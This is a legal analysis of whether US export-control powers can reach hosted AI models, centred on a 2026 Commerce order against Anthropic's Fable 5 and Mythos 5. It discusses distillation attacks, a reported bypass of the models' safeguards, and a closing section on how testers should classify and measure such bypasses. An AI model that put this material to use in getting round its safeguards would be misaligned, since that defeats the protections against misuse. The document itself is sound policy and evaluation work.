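According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably defend treating access as an export by pointing to distillation, in which a group sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The new model can gain much of the original's ability without anyone copying the weights. If enough access gives a foreign laboratory what it would have wanted from the weights, the government can argue that access releases the technology a little at a time.

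Distillation is a real concern. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories used it to extract abilities from its models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a single-source report suggesting that the June order was partly a response to fears that a China-linked group would distill Mythos. Members of both parties later proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on countering distillation campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

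However, the argument is a weak reading of the word "release". Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is possible but slow. BIS does not treat handing over object code in the United States as a release of the source code merely because a determined recipient could reconstruct it. The comparison would lose some force if distillation were inexpensive and reliable. Even then, a distiller gets a different set of weights that imitates the original's behavior, without anyone revealing the original weights.

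Commerce would have a stronger argument if it said that the model's replies are themselves technology, because a distiller uses them to develop another model. The replies leave the country, so Commerce would have no difficulty showing a release. It would still have to show that they were "necessary" for that development, when the distiller might have trained on other data. More importantly, this argument covers only distillation. It could justify restricting accounts that query in bulk, or the laboratories behind them, but not requiring a hospital in Toronto to get a license to summarize its patients' notes.

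Section 734.19(b), which BIS added in December 2024, offers another possible argument. Under it, "software keys" that let someone use software need the same authorization as the software itself. A government lawyer could argue that a customer's login, or the code with which a customer's program connects to the model, is such a key. If so, giving one to a person in Canada would need a license whenever sending the model there would, whether or not the weights moved. But BIS describes these keys as "software license keys", which ordinarily unlock a copy that the customer already has or is about to receive, whereas a login identifies a customer to a service. BIS would also have to explain why it had used a provision on license keys to reverse, without saying so, its 2014 opinion, which it still publishes. The argument is worth considering, but it would be surprising if BIS had brought every online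 program within export control this way.

Under the current rules, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export of the model. This is more certain for foreign users inside the United States than for users abroad, and less certain for anyone whose query volume suggests distillation.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The proposed Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to give BIS clearer authority to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026, and according to Mayer Brown it was still pending on June 30. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

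Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have the power. Rozenshtein writes that the House felt the bill was necessary because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of US software over the internet. This is a fair inference about what the House believed, but it isn't strong evidence of what ECRA means. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and courts usually give little weight to one chamber's view of a statute that an earlier Congress enacted.

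The debate in Congress has also been mostly about chips. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, Reps. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer complained that China could evade the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Their bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. The sponsors evidently still saw remote access as a gap in the law, although Commerce had just claimed the power to license remote access to a model.

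BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing is perhaps stronger evidence. It requires a license to supply chips for a data center, but not for a customer to use those chips. If BIS were confident that it could license remote access directly, it would have had less reason to regulate the hardware instead. It might still have preferred to do so, because a rule about chips is harder to challenge in court.

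If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, whether hosted access is an export would matter far less. BIS would still have to show that the model was subject to the EAR and that there were grounds for requiring a license.

### Outputs

Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs are themselves technology. This avoids the difficulty about access, because a reply is sent to the user. A user abroad receives a transmission out of the United States, and a foreign user inside the country receives a written exchange. The suggestion also makes sense of the reservation in BIS's 2014 opinion, since processed data returned to the user could contain technology even if the program stays on the server.

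Some replies would almost certainly count as exports. Suppose a user abroad asks how to make a component on the control list, and the model gives correct, detailed instructions that nobody has published. If an American engineer emailed the same instructions, BIS would call it an export of technology, and the definition does not depend on whether a person wrote them. A reply can also be software, as when a model writes the source code for a working program that attacks a particular system. The need for a license then depends on whether the program fits an entry on the list or is subject to an end-use control.

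But most replies would not qualify, even on technical subjects. The rules exclude information already available to the public, including explanations of well-known security flaws and much else that a model learned from public websites. They also exclude non-proprietary descriptions of systems. BIS offered a rough test in 2016: whether the owner of the information would readily share it with competitors. This test is useful for a company's engineering files but awkward for a model's replies, because no owner was keeping them secret before the model produced them.

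The EAR also limit what is controlled by using "necessary" and "required" for different purposes, although Mayer Brown writes that they use "required" where the statute has "necessary". Information that is "necessary" for an item's development, production or use is technology subject to the EAR. Many list entries control only technology that is "required", which BIS explains as technology peculiarly responsible for the features that make an item controlled. General programming advice might be necessary for writing a hacking tool, but it is not peculiarly responsible for what makes the tool dangerous. Where an entry controls technology for the "use" of an item, BIS's policy is that the technology must cover all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, so operating instructions alone are not enough.

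It is also unclear who counts as the exporter of a model's reply. In 2009 BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data that a customer produces on the provider's machines and then exports. A provider of a hosted model could claim the same treatment, which seems right when an American user forwards the model's answer to a colleague in Brazil. The claim is less convincing when the provider's own model writes the answer and the provider's server sends it directly to Brazil.

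These limits make the theory a poor basis for banning a whole model. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce's letter did not identify the controlled items that Anthropic's models would help develop. It also suggests that restricting replies nobody has yet requested looks like restricting potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification: that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous replies. The government would have to support that claim with testing.

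The theory could support a narrower order. BIS could name the kinds of information that concern it, identify the controlled items that this information helps someone build or use, and require a license before a provider sends it to specified countries. A provider could at least try to comply by filtering, without knowing every user's nationality.

### The European definition

The European Union has a broader definition of electronic export. Article 2 of its main dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, covers sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, and also "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies outside it. On its face, a company in Paris exports a controlled file when it puts the file where someone in Toronto can open it, even if nobody there has done so. BIS excludes similar potential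 access from its definition of "release".

The EU wording does not clearly settle whether a hosted model is an export. It refers to software and technology, and a user who can question a model cannot obtain its weights. The Paris company could therefore argue that it has made a service available, not the software. A European authority could reply that software is available to anyone who can run it, which is easier to argue under the European wording than under the American one. Even if the hosted model is an export, the company needs an EU license only if the item is on the EU's list or one of the end-use controls applies.

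Under section 734.17 of the US export regulations, making certain encryption software available for transfer abroad counts as an export unless the person offering it takes adequate precautions. This suggests that BIS writes a special rule when it wants availability to count. Even this rule concerns software that someone abroad could transfer, so it would not clearly cover a program that stays on the server.

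European law is narrower in one respect, because it has no general equivalent of the deemed export. Whether a transfer counts as an export depends on whether the item goes outside the customs territory, not on the recipient's nationality. An Indian engineer who opens a model's weights in a Paris office would usually not cause an export, although separate rules on technical assistance can apply to visitors from abroad. The EU's control list also excludes software and technology in the public domain, so an open-weight release should normally be free of export controls there too.

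### Some worked examples

The table applies the US definitions to transactions that a developer or its customers might carry out. A "yes" means that the transaction involves an export or release for which BIS could require a license, even if it hasn't done so. For example, the November rule removed the entry for weights, so a developer sending weights to Germany may well need no license unless BIS has told it otherwise.

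| Transaction | Export or release under the EAR? | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| A US developer copies unpublished weights to a data center in Germany and runs the model there. | Yes. It has transmitted an item out of the country. | Very |
| The developer stores an encrypted backup of the weights in Germany and keeps the keys to itself. | No, if the encryption meets the conditions in section 734.18. Decrypting the weights there may need permission. | Very |
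| An Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens and copies the weights in a California laboratory. | Probably yes, as a deemed export to India. The developer's best reply is that weights resemble object code. | Fairly |
| A hospital worker in Toronto asks a hosted model to summarize some notes. | Probably no. The model stays on the server, and the summary is not technology. | Fairly, though Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 |
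| A foreign laboratory sends a hosted model millions of questions in order to train a competitor. | Possibly, if the replies count as technology for developing the new model. It probably does not release the original model. | Not very |
| A hosted model gives a user abroad detailed, unpublished instructions for making a controlled component. | Yes, as an export of technology. It is less clear whether the provider or the user is responsible. | Fairly |
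| Someone in Brazil downloads weights that the developer has posted for anyone to use and pass on. | No. Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR. | Very, unless the developer limits who may receive or share them |

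## Choosing the legal power

Even if a model or its replies count as an export, BIS still needs a legal power that fits the item, the recipients and the risk. Officials have at least seven options. BIS can add the item to the Commerce Control List, in an ordinary entry or a temporary one called 0Y521. Commerce can impose an interim control on an emerging technology under section 4817 of ECRA, or write to one company under an end-use rule such as section 744.22 of the EAR. It can also add a foreign organization to the Entity List, a public list of parties that exporters may not supply without a license. Outside export control law, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, and Commerce has separate powers over information technology supply chains.

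| Power | Trigger | Reach | Speed and duration | Consultation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New list entry | A technical description and a reason for control | Every exporter of a matching item, to the countries BIS chooses | Usually months; lasts until BIS amends the list | Normally Defense, State and Energy | Slow to write, and thresholds go out of date |
| 0Y521 | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason | Every exporter of a matching item, usually to all countries but Canada | Faster; one year, renewable | Defense and State must agree | BIS must still describe the item in public |
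| Interim control (section 4817) | An interagency finding that a technology is essential to national security | Anyone Commerce informs, for any destination | Immediate once the finding exists; no fixed end | Defense, Energy and State, with public comment | The finding can take years |
| Is-informed letter (section 744.22) | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | The company that receives the letter | Immediate; lasts until BIS withdraws it | None, according to BIS | Concerns only a few countries |
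| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting that a foreign party threatens US interests | Everyone who supplies that party | Weeks or months; lasts until removal | A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | Covers only parties that BIS can name |
| IEEPA | A national emergency over a foreign threat | Transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, including services | Days; one year, renewable | The president must consult Congress where possible | Exempts informational materials |
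| Supply chain powers | A risk from technology that a foreign adversary's companies supply | People in the United States who buy or use it | Usually months; lasts until Commerce withdraws it | Other agencies | Designed for technology entering the country |

The first five powers apply only when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item subject to the EAR, so switching between them would not strengthen a weak claim that hosted access is an export. Relying on IEEPA might help, because it also covers services.

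### List entries and the AI diffusion rule

BIS has put AI models on the control list once. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, it published a rule on AI diffusion that created ECCN 4E091, an entry that covered only weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters needed a license to send the weights of a closed model anywhere in the world if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications).

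A developer can tell without help whether this kind of threshold requires it to get a license, because it usually knows before training starts how much computing it plans to use. But the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. By distilling a stronger model, a laboratory might produce one with dangerous hacking abilities using far less than 10^26 operations.

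BIS limited the entry to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It could hardly have included open weights, because published technology is outside the EAR. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that other public models could reproduce Amazon's findings.

The rule also addressed customers who train their own model on rented American computers instead of receiving a shipment of weights. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a new "red flag" (a warning sign that BIS expects companies to investigate) for US cloud providers whose services someone might use to train an advanced model and divert it.

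The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. This left even exporters who did not deal in weights uncertain, because the rule had moved an older license requirement for chips from one section of the EAR to another. After the announcement, exporters asked BIS whether that requirement still applied. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS answered that the chips still needed a license if they were going to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

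ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the published regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. According to Harvard Law Review, a list-based control was an unlikely route because BIS had rescinded the rule, but BIS had then only announced the rescission. If Anthropic's models exceeded the threshold, Commerce could in principle have said that it would start enforcing the entry. That would have revived a rule it had criticized for stifling innovation, and it would not have cut off foreign customers, who never receive the weights.

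BIS uses 0Y521 for items that it wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The Y stands for a letter showing the type of item, so weights would go under 0E521 if BIS treated them as technology and 0D521 if it treated them as software. BIS used 0D521 in 2020 for a program that analyzes satellite images. The Defense and State departments must agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy requires a control. The entry expires after a year. BIS can renew it twice if the United States has proposed the same control to its partners in an international export control group. After that, BIS can renew it only if the head of BIS finds that national security or foreign policy justifies it.

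Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for frontier models once it has identified the technical features that worry it, so that every developer knows which models are covered. Such an entry would have answered the complaint that the June order singled out one company, and it would have required Commerce to describe the danger. If Anthropic's tests were right, an entry describing only the abilities in Amazon's report would also have covered several competitors' models. To cover only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce would have needed evidence that they could do something the other models could not.

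### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick instead cited section 4817, which has no list of countries and mentions private notices. Its difficulty is the procedure that comes first.

50 U.S.C. § 4817 requires the president to set up and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments take part, along with any other appropriate agencies. They draw on public and classified information, including intelligence, material from government reviews of foreign investment, and advice from Commerce's technical committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The process must include a public comment period, although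 the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most export rules from the usual comment requirements.

The Secretary of Commerce must then control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out this process. The Secretary may do so by publishing regulations or by imposing interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a license. The Secretary may therefore lawfully impose an interim control by private letter. The dispute is over how early the Secretary may send one.

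The government can argue that "interim" would mean little if the Secretary had to wait for the whole process to end. Public comment takes months, during which a developer could release a model worldwide within hours. Congress presumably mentioned notices to individuals because it expected Commerce to act before finishing its rules.

This account of the purpose is sensible, but it fits the text poorly. Congress gave the Secretary two ways to control technology that the agencies have identified, interim controls and published regulations. The word "interim" still has a use on this reading, because a letter can take effect on the day the agencies identify a technology, before a rule is published. A more flexible reading would let Commerce send a letter before the public has commented, but it would still require the agencies to agree first. It also strains the text, because Congress made the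 comment period part of the identification process.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order needed no interagency review. That is probably true of a letter based on an end-use rule, but as an account of section 4817 it omits the finding on which that power depends.

Commerce could try to rely on its first consultation on emerging technologies, which ran into January 2019 and named artificial intelligence as one of the categories under consideration. But asking whether a field contains technology worth controlling does not identify a technology, and Commerce did little with the answers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a congressional commission's criticism that Commerce had asked for comments on both emerging and foundational technologies but had not produced the lists. In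 *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), its guide to the new law, Akin Gump had expected a "regular order process" for adding these technologies to the EAR.

The four members of Congress asked Lutnick about this procedure in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They cited the paragraph on how strict a control should be, but the comment requirement is in subsection (a)(2). The paragraph they cited also creates a problem for Commerce, because when the Secretary sets the level of control, he must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. He must at least require a license for embargoed countries. Congress set no maximum, so he could require one worldwide, but an order that treats Canada and China alike gives little evidence that Commerce considered the differences between them.

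Congress also allowed the Secretary not to require a license for the sale of a finished item and its associated technology if the seller generally offers both to its customers. This exception is optional, so Anthropic could not have demanded it, but it suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of the know-how behind products. The June order withdrew a product that Anthropic had already put on sale.

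### Military-intelligence users

BIS can issue an is-informed letter under section 744.22 if there is an unacceptable risk that "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR will go to a military-intelligence end use or end user. It does not need to make a finding about emerging technology. The February 2025 version of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers two groups of heavily restricted countries, which include Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba.

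An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization belonging to one of these countries' armed services or national guards, such as Russia's GRU. An end use covers only work that supports such an organization by developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items on certain US lists, or by building something into those items. A model that helps the GRU break into a power company is therefore easier to bring under the rule as a service to an end user than as an end use.

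The June order covered every foreign person in every country. The best defense of that breadth is that BIS does not have to show that a particular customer is a spy, because the rule also covers the risk of "diversion" from a harmless customer to a harmful one. Diversion is easy with a hosted model. Opening an account takes minutes, and a foreign intelligence service can hide its location or use a front company in a friendly country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it could not credibly promise that none of them worked for a service such as Russia's GRU.

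This defense has some support. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Commerce also seems to have seen the order this way. According to Axios, the second letter said that officials had evaluated "diversion risks" before they let trusted partners use Mythos 5.

Almost any valuable item could be diverted from almost anywhere. If the possibility of diversion were enough, the list of countries in section 744.22 would have no effect, and BIS could require a license to export any American product to anyone by sending its maker a letter. "Specific exports" is also an odd way to describe all exports of a product worldwide, although Commerce could reply that it had specified two models. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

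Nationality is also a poor guide to the risk. A front company can use an American's account as easily as a Canadian's. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whom the company could identify and supervise. Two weeks later, Commerce wrote an exemption based on institutions, which suggests that a narrower order had been possible.

The rule on license applications shows how badly section 744.22 fits ordinary customers. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for the GRU, but on a literal reading it would also have applied to a hospital in Toronto that wanted to use a model to summarize its notes.

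The government might fall back on section 4813(a)(15) of ECRA, a general provision on informing people that they need a license, which the four members of Congress also asked about. The provision names no countries, but it concerns how Commerce gives notice and is hard to read as a basis for requiring a license.

Section 744.22 would probably support an order covering accounts with some link to the named countries or to places where Commerce has evidence of a diversion route. A worldwide order might be defensible for a few days while the developer checks its users, but one with no end date is much harder to defend.

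Commerce had a more direct way to stop Anthropic from serving foreign military intelligence. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) barred U.S. persons from supporting military-intelligence users in certain ways without a license. The rule regulates the support itself, so Commerce would not have to prove that a hosted model was an export. This suits an online service much better, although it could not justify cutting off the Toronto hospital either. When BIS wanted to extend these rules to other security bodies and "military-support end users", it published proposals for comment, including *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024).

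### The Entity List

If officials know which foreign organization worries them, such as a laboratory that distills American models, they can put it on the Entity List. Every developer would then have to treat that organization the same way, and the hospital in Toronto would keep its access.

The list has two drawbacks here. It restricts only the supply of items subject to the EAR, so a listed laboratory could argue that its use of a hosted model is not covered. The laboratory could also open accounts through a subsidiary. BIS expanded the restrictions to cover companies that listed parties own, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended that change for a year. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026 unless BIS extended it, so a developer that screens its customers needs to check which version of the rule applies.

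Commerce was barely using the Entity List by the time of the June order. BIS had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, cited by S&P Global. Other critics think the list has grown too much. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, notes that ECRA calls for unilateral controls to be narrowly targeted and argues that the list increasingly fails this test. If a list of named organizations is too broad for ECRA, an order covering every foreigner is much more so.

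### Emergency powers and supply chains

IEEPA lets the president regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Presidents relied on it for years to keep export controls in force when the old export statute had lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, ECRA has no expiration date, so presidents no longer need IEEPA for that purpose.

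IEEPA is attractive for controlling hosted models because it covers services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain "cloud-based services", as Harvard Law Review points out, so an order under IEEPA could restrict access without calling it an export. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, but a sanctions order can name parties or whole categories of service.

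IEEPA's main limit is the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using the statute to regulate, directly or indirectly, the export of information or informational materials in any format. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked part of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the ban probably violated the amendment.

A model's replies look like information in the ordinary sense, but the Treasury's rules limit the exception to material that already exists. Most TikTok videos exist before someone watches them, whereas a model writes each reply on request. A developer would answer that the statute itself contains no such limit. The case for exempting weights is weaker, because people use them to run a program rather than read them. Under the amendment, the exception also does not cover exports that the government controls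 for certain security reasons under a 1979 statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, and it is unclear whether this exclusion now covers controls under ECRA.

Harvard Law Review treats the Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true in general, but section 4817 applies the same limit by forbidding Commerce to use that section to control technology described in IEEPA's exceptions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argues in a lawsuit that the June order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Section 4817 gives Legion a textual basis for its informational-materials argument against the part of the order that rests on that section, but not against the part that rests on section 744.22.

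Commerce's supply chain powers are the least suitable of the seven legal powers. They come from Executive Order 13873, which used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information technology. The order lets Commerce block technology that companies under a foreign adversary's control design, make or supply, so it might keep a Chinese model out of American power stations. But Anthropic's models are American and were going abroad. Members of Congress have wanted Commerce to make more use of these powers for their original purpose. At the July hearing, Republican Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on a request from four committee chairmen about risky foreign equipment, including subsea cables.

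### Remote computing through the end use of chips

BIS used none of these arguments about access when it decided in November 2026 to restrict remote access to computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a license for advanced chips going into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The requirement applies if the exporter knows of that use, and it also covers customers whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places.

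"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and the threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS counts data centers that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings. The rule still applies if the chips are built into foreign-made servers with little other American content. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt. BIS reviews license applications case by case, without the presumption of denial in section 744.22.

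The rule's separate license requirement for chips going to Thailand also applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, because BIS found an unacceptable risk of diversion in all five. The same concern would have to justify the June order, but for the chip requirement BIS named the countries and published the rule.

Section 744.24 has a legal advantage because shipping a chip to Malaysia is undisputedly an export. BIS has long asked what buyers will do with the goods, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is one possible use. BIS therefore did not have to withdraw its 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule narrows that position without overturning it entirely.

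The argument becomes weaker after the chips have arrived. Suppose that a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and two years later rents most of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips have not moved, but under the EAR, a change of use within a foreign country counts as a transfer, so the operator needs a license. The argument holds here because the use has changed, but it is harder to identify a transfer when a data center was already serving the Shanghai company before the rule and continues to do so. BIS gives these operators 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a warning about their next shipment than a claim that the existing service is unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

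BIS could not have used this method against Fable 5, at least for the copies that Anthropic ran in the United States, because no chips or weights had left the country. It could use a similar method when a developer wants to run a closed model in a foreign data center. Sending the weights there is an export, so BIS could require a license with conditions on who may use the model.

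## Showing that the risk meets the legal threshold

BIS needs facts that satisfy the legal test for whichever power it uses. The four tests that matter most for AI models concern where an export may end up, how important a technology is, what a foreign party has done, and whether someone is likely to break the export rules.

| Power | Words of the test | What BIS or Commerce must show | Who decides | Standard of proof |
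|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter (section 744.22) | "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" | That specific exports may reach military intelligence in certain countries | BIS | None stated |
| Interim control (section 4817) | "essential to the national security of the United States" | That the technology itself is this important | Several agencies identify the technology, then Commerce controls it | None stated |
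| Entity List (section 744.11) | "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | That a particular foreign party has acted against US interests or may well do so | The End-User Review Committee, drawn from several departments | Reasonable cause |
| Temporary denial order (section 766.24) | "necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation" | That someone is likely to violate export law | An assistant secretary of commerce, at BIS's request | A "showing" by BIS; "reason to believe" on appeal |

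None of the four expressly requires BIS to prove that harm is more likely than not, which is the usual standard in a civil case.

BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* does not define "unacceptable". To apply the word, an official has to estimate how likely diversion is and how much damage it would do, and then decide how much risk the government will tolerate. A very small chance of diversion might be unacceptable if the result could be a blackout. But the risk must involve a military-intelligence organization, so evidence that criminals could misuse a model does not meet the test.

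The Entity List rule, BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, contains both the "unacceptable risk" and "specific and articulable facts" tests. BIS can send a letter about a customer if there is an unacceptable risk that the customer is a front for a listed party. If the customer has no such link, BIS needs specific facts about the customer. This suggests that "unacceptable risk" is the easier test to meet. However, BIS uses it there only after it has shown facts about the listed party. The countries and organizations named in section 744.22 play a role similar to the listed party's, so the easier test is harder to justify for an order that goes far beyond them.

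Section 4817 also requires that a technology be "essential" to national security, but a flaw in one product's safeguards is weak evidence of how important the underlying technology is. If the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 were essential to national security on June 12, they were just as essential on June 9, when Anthropic released the model and nobody had reported a bypass. Amazon's finding better supports a letter under section 744.22, because a bypass could make it easier for a foreign intelligence service to use Fable 5.

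The Entity List test is the most concrete of the four. BIS gives examples of conduct that could meet it, such as supporting terrorism or obstructing an official who is checking how a buyer uses American goods. BIS cannot list a U.S. person, so it could not list Anthropic, but it could list a foreign laboratory that misuses Fable 5.

For a temporary denial order, a violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", according to eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, so BIS does not have to know when it will happen. BIS can point to past conduct that was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again, rather than technical or negligent". For example, in one order in the Federal Register (2025), investigators found that the owner of a Florida freight company had helped send American goods to Russia, told contacts in Russia and Türkiye how to get around the controls,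 and falsified shipping documents.

BIS could not have used such an order against Anthropic on June 11. Unless some other license requirement already applied, the company would not have broken any rule by serving foreign customers, however dangerous the model was.

### Foreign availability and the effect on US developers

Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, agencies must weigh foreign development of a technology, harm to US development and a control's likely effectiveness.

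Congress had good reason to include these factors, because a control has drawbacks whether or not it works. If a foreign buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere, the American seller loses the sale, a foreign competitor earns money to develop its next product, and the buyer still gets the capability. In ECRA's opening policy statement, Congress treats American leadership in science and technology as a national security interest in its own right. It also says that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective.

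A control on an AI model can also slow American development directly, because the deemed-export rule applies to the developer's foreign engineers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that each unpredictable interruption also pushes customers toward Chinese models, which are now cheap enough and close enough to the best American ones to attract them. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for customers who switched in June.

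Restricting access to a model also deprives defenders of a tool for finding flaws. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found them. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches. Krikorian takes this as a reason to keep the models available. An official could use the same numbers to argue for restricting them, because they suggest that a model can find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

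The agencies must consider these factors, but the factors are not binding. Congress also expected the United States to seek help from other countries, and the State Department must propose that international export control groups adopt controls on any technology identified under section 4817. If a group has not adopted the controls within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing the U.S. controls without it.

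Section 744.22 contains no similar list of factors. But ECRA's policy statement applies to every control under the statute, and under the U.S. Code the authority may be used "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in that statement. "All" is hard to take literally because a control that protects security often harms competitiveness. A reasonable reading is that BIS must at least consider each objective, including the objective of using controls only to the extent necessary.

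ECRA also tells Commerce to set up a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item makes a control ineffective. BIS has an old procedure of this kind in BIS's *Part 768*. It applies only to items controlled for national security reasons, and has four conditions:

- The item is available in fact to the country concerned.
- It comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to defeat the purpose of the control.
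- It is of comparable quality.

The procedure is outdated. BIS still cites a largely repealed 1979 statute as its authority and lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, as "controlled countries". The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide on a company's claim, so the procedure is of little help to a company whose product went offline overnight. Even if the claim succeeds, the president can keep the control for national security reasons, but must then negotiate with the countries where the item is available.

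The four conditions still help test the argument that other models can do the same thing. Most of the models in Anthropic's June comparison, including GPT-5.5 and several older Claude models, are American. They may show that Commerce treated Anthropic inconsistently, but they are not foreign sources, and BIS could try to restrict them as well. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 is much better evidence of foreign availability. According to Krikorian, its developer, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive license in the week of the order, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Quantity is hardly an issue for a file that anyone can copy, although the user still needs computers to run it.

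Quality is harder to judge. BIS compares items by function, performance and anything else that matters to the control's purpose. Kimi K2.7 was probably comparable to Fable 5 if the purpose was to stop foreigners from finding simple software flaws, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't establish whether it was comparable if the purpose was to stop them from taking over a company's network. Krikorian accepts that the Chinese releases do not prove parity with Mythos.

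When a company relies on a third party's oral statement, BIS asks it to supply a memorandum of the conversation if it cannot get one from the source. The government should follow the same rule, since according to Anthropic, the government offered only verbal evidence of the bypass.

### Questions of fact

An official can turn any of these tests into questions that a tester or an intelligence analyst could answer:

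1. What can the model do without its safeguards?
2. How reliably can someone bypass the safeguards, and how much of that ability do they get?
3. Who could use it, and for what?
4. How much would it add to the tools those people already have?
5. Would a narrower measure reduce the risk enough?

The risk depends on the first four factors together. A bypass that works every time adds little risk if it only unlocks what a free model can already do, and a very capable model adds little if nobody can get past its safeguards.

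The answer to the second question depends partly on what the bypass unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes a minor bypass, which unlocks work that its filters block as a precaution, from a narrow harmful bypass, which unlocks one dangerous behavior, and from a universal bypass. One success does not show which kind a tester has found, so the tester should try the method on different and harder tasks and report how many attempts and how much skill it took.

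For the fifth question, Rasser suggests measures that get stricter as the risk grows. If a model's safeguards had a narrow bypass, the developer would have to patch it and monitor use. If the model gave attackers moderate help, the developer might have to limit access and keep more detailed logs. If the model had dangerous abilities and people could get past its safeguards, the government would restrict access temporarily. The government would issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. Rasser is proposing new legislation, but an official could use the proposal now to check whether a worldwide license requirement goes further than the evidence supports.

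#### What good technical evidence looks like

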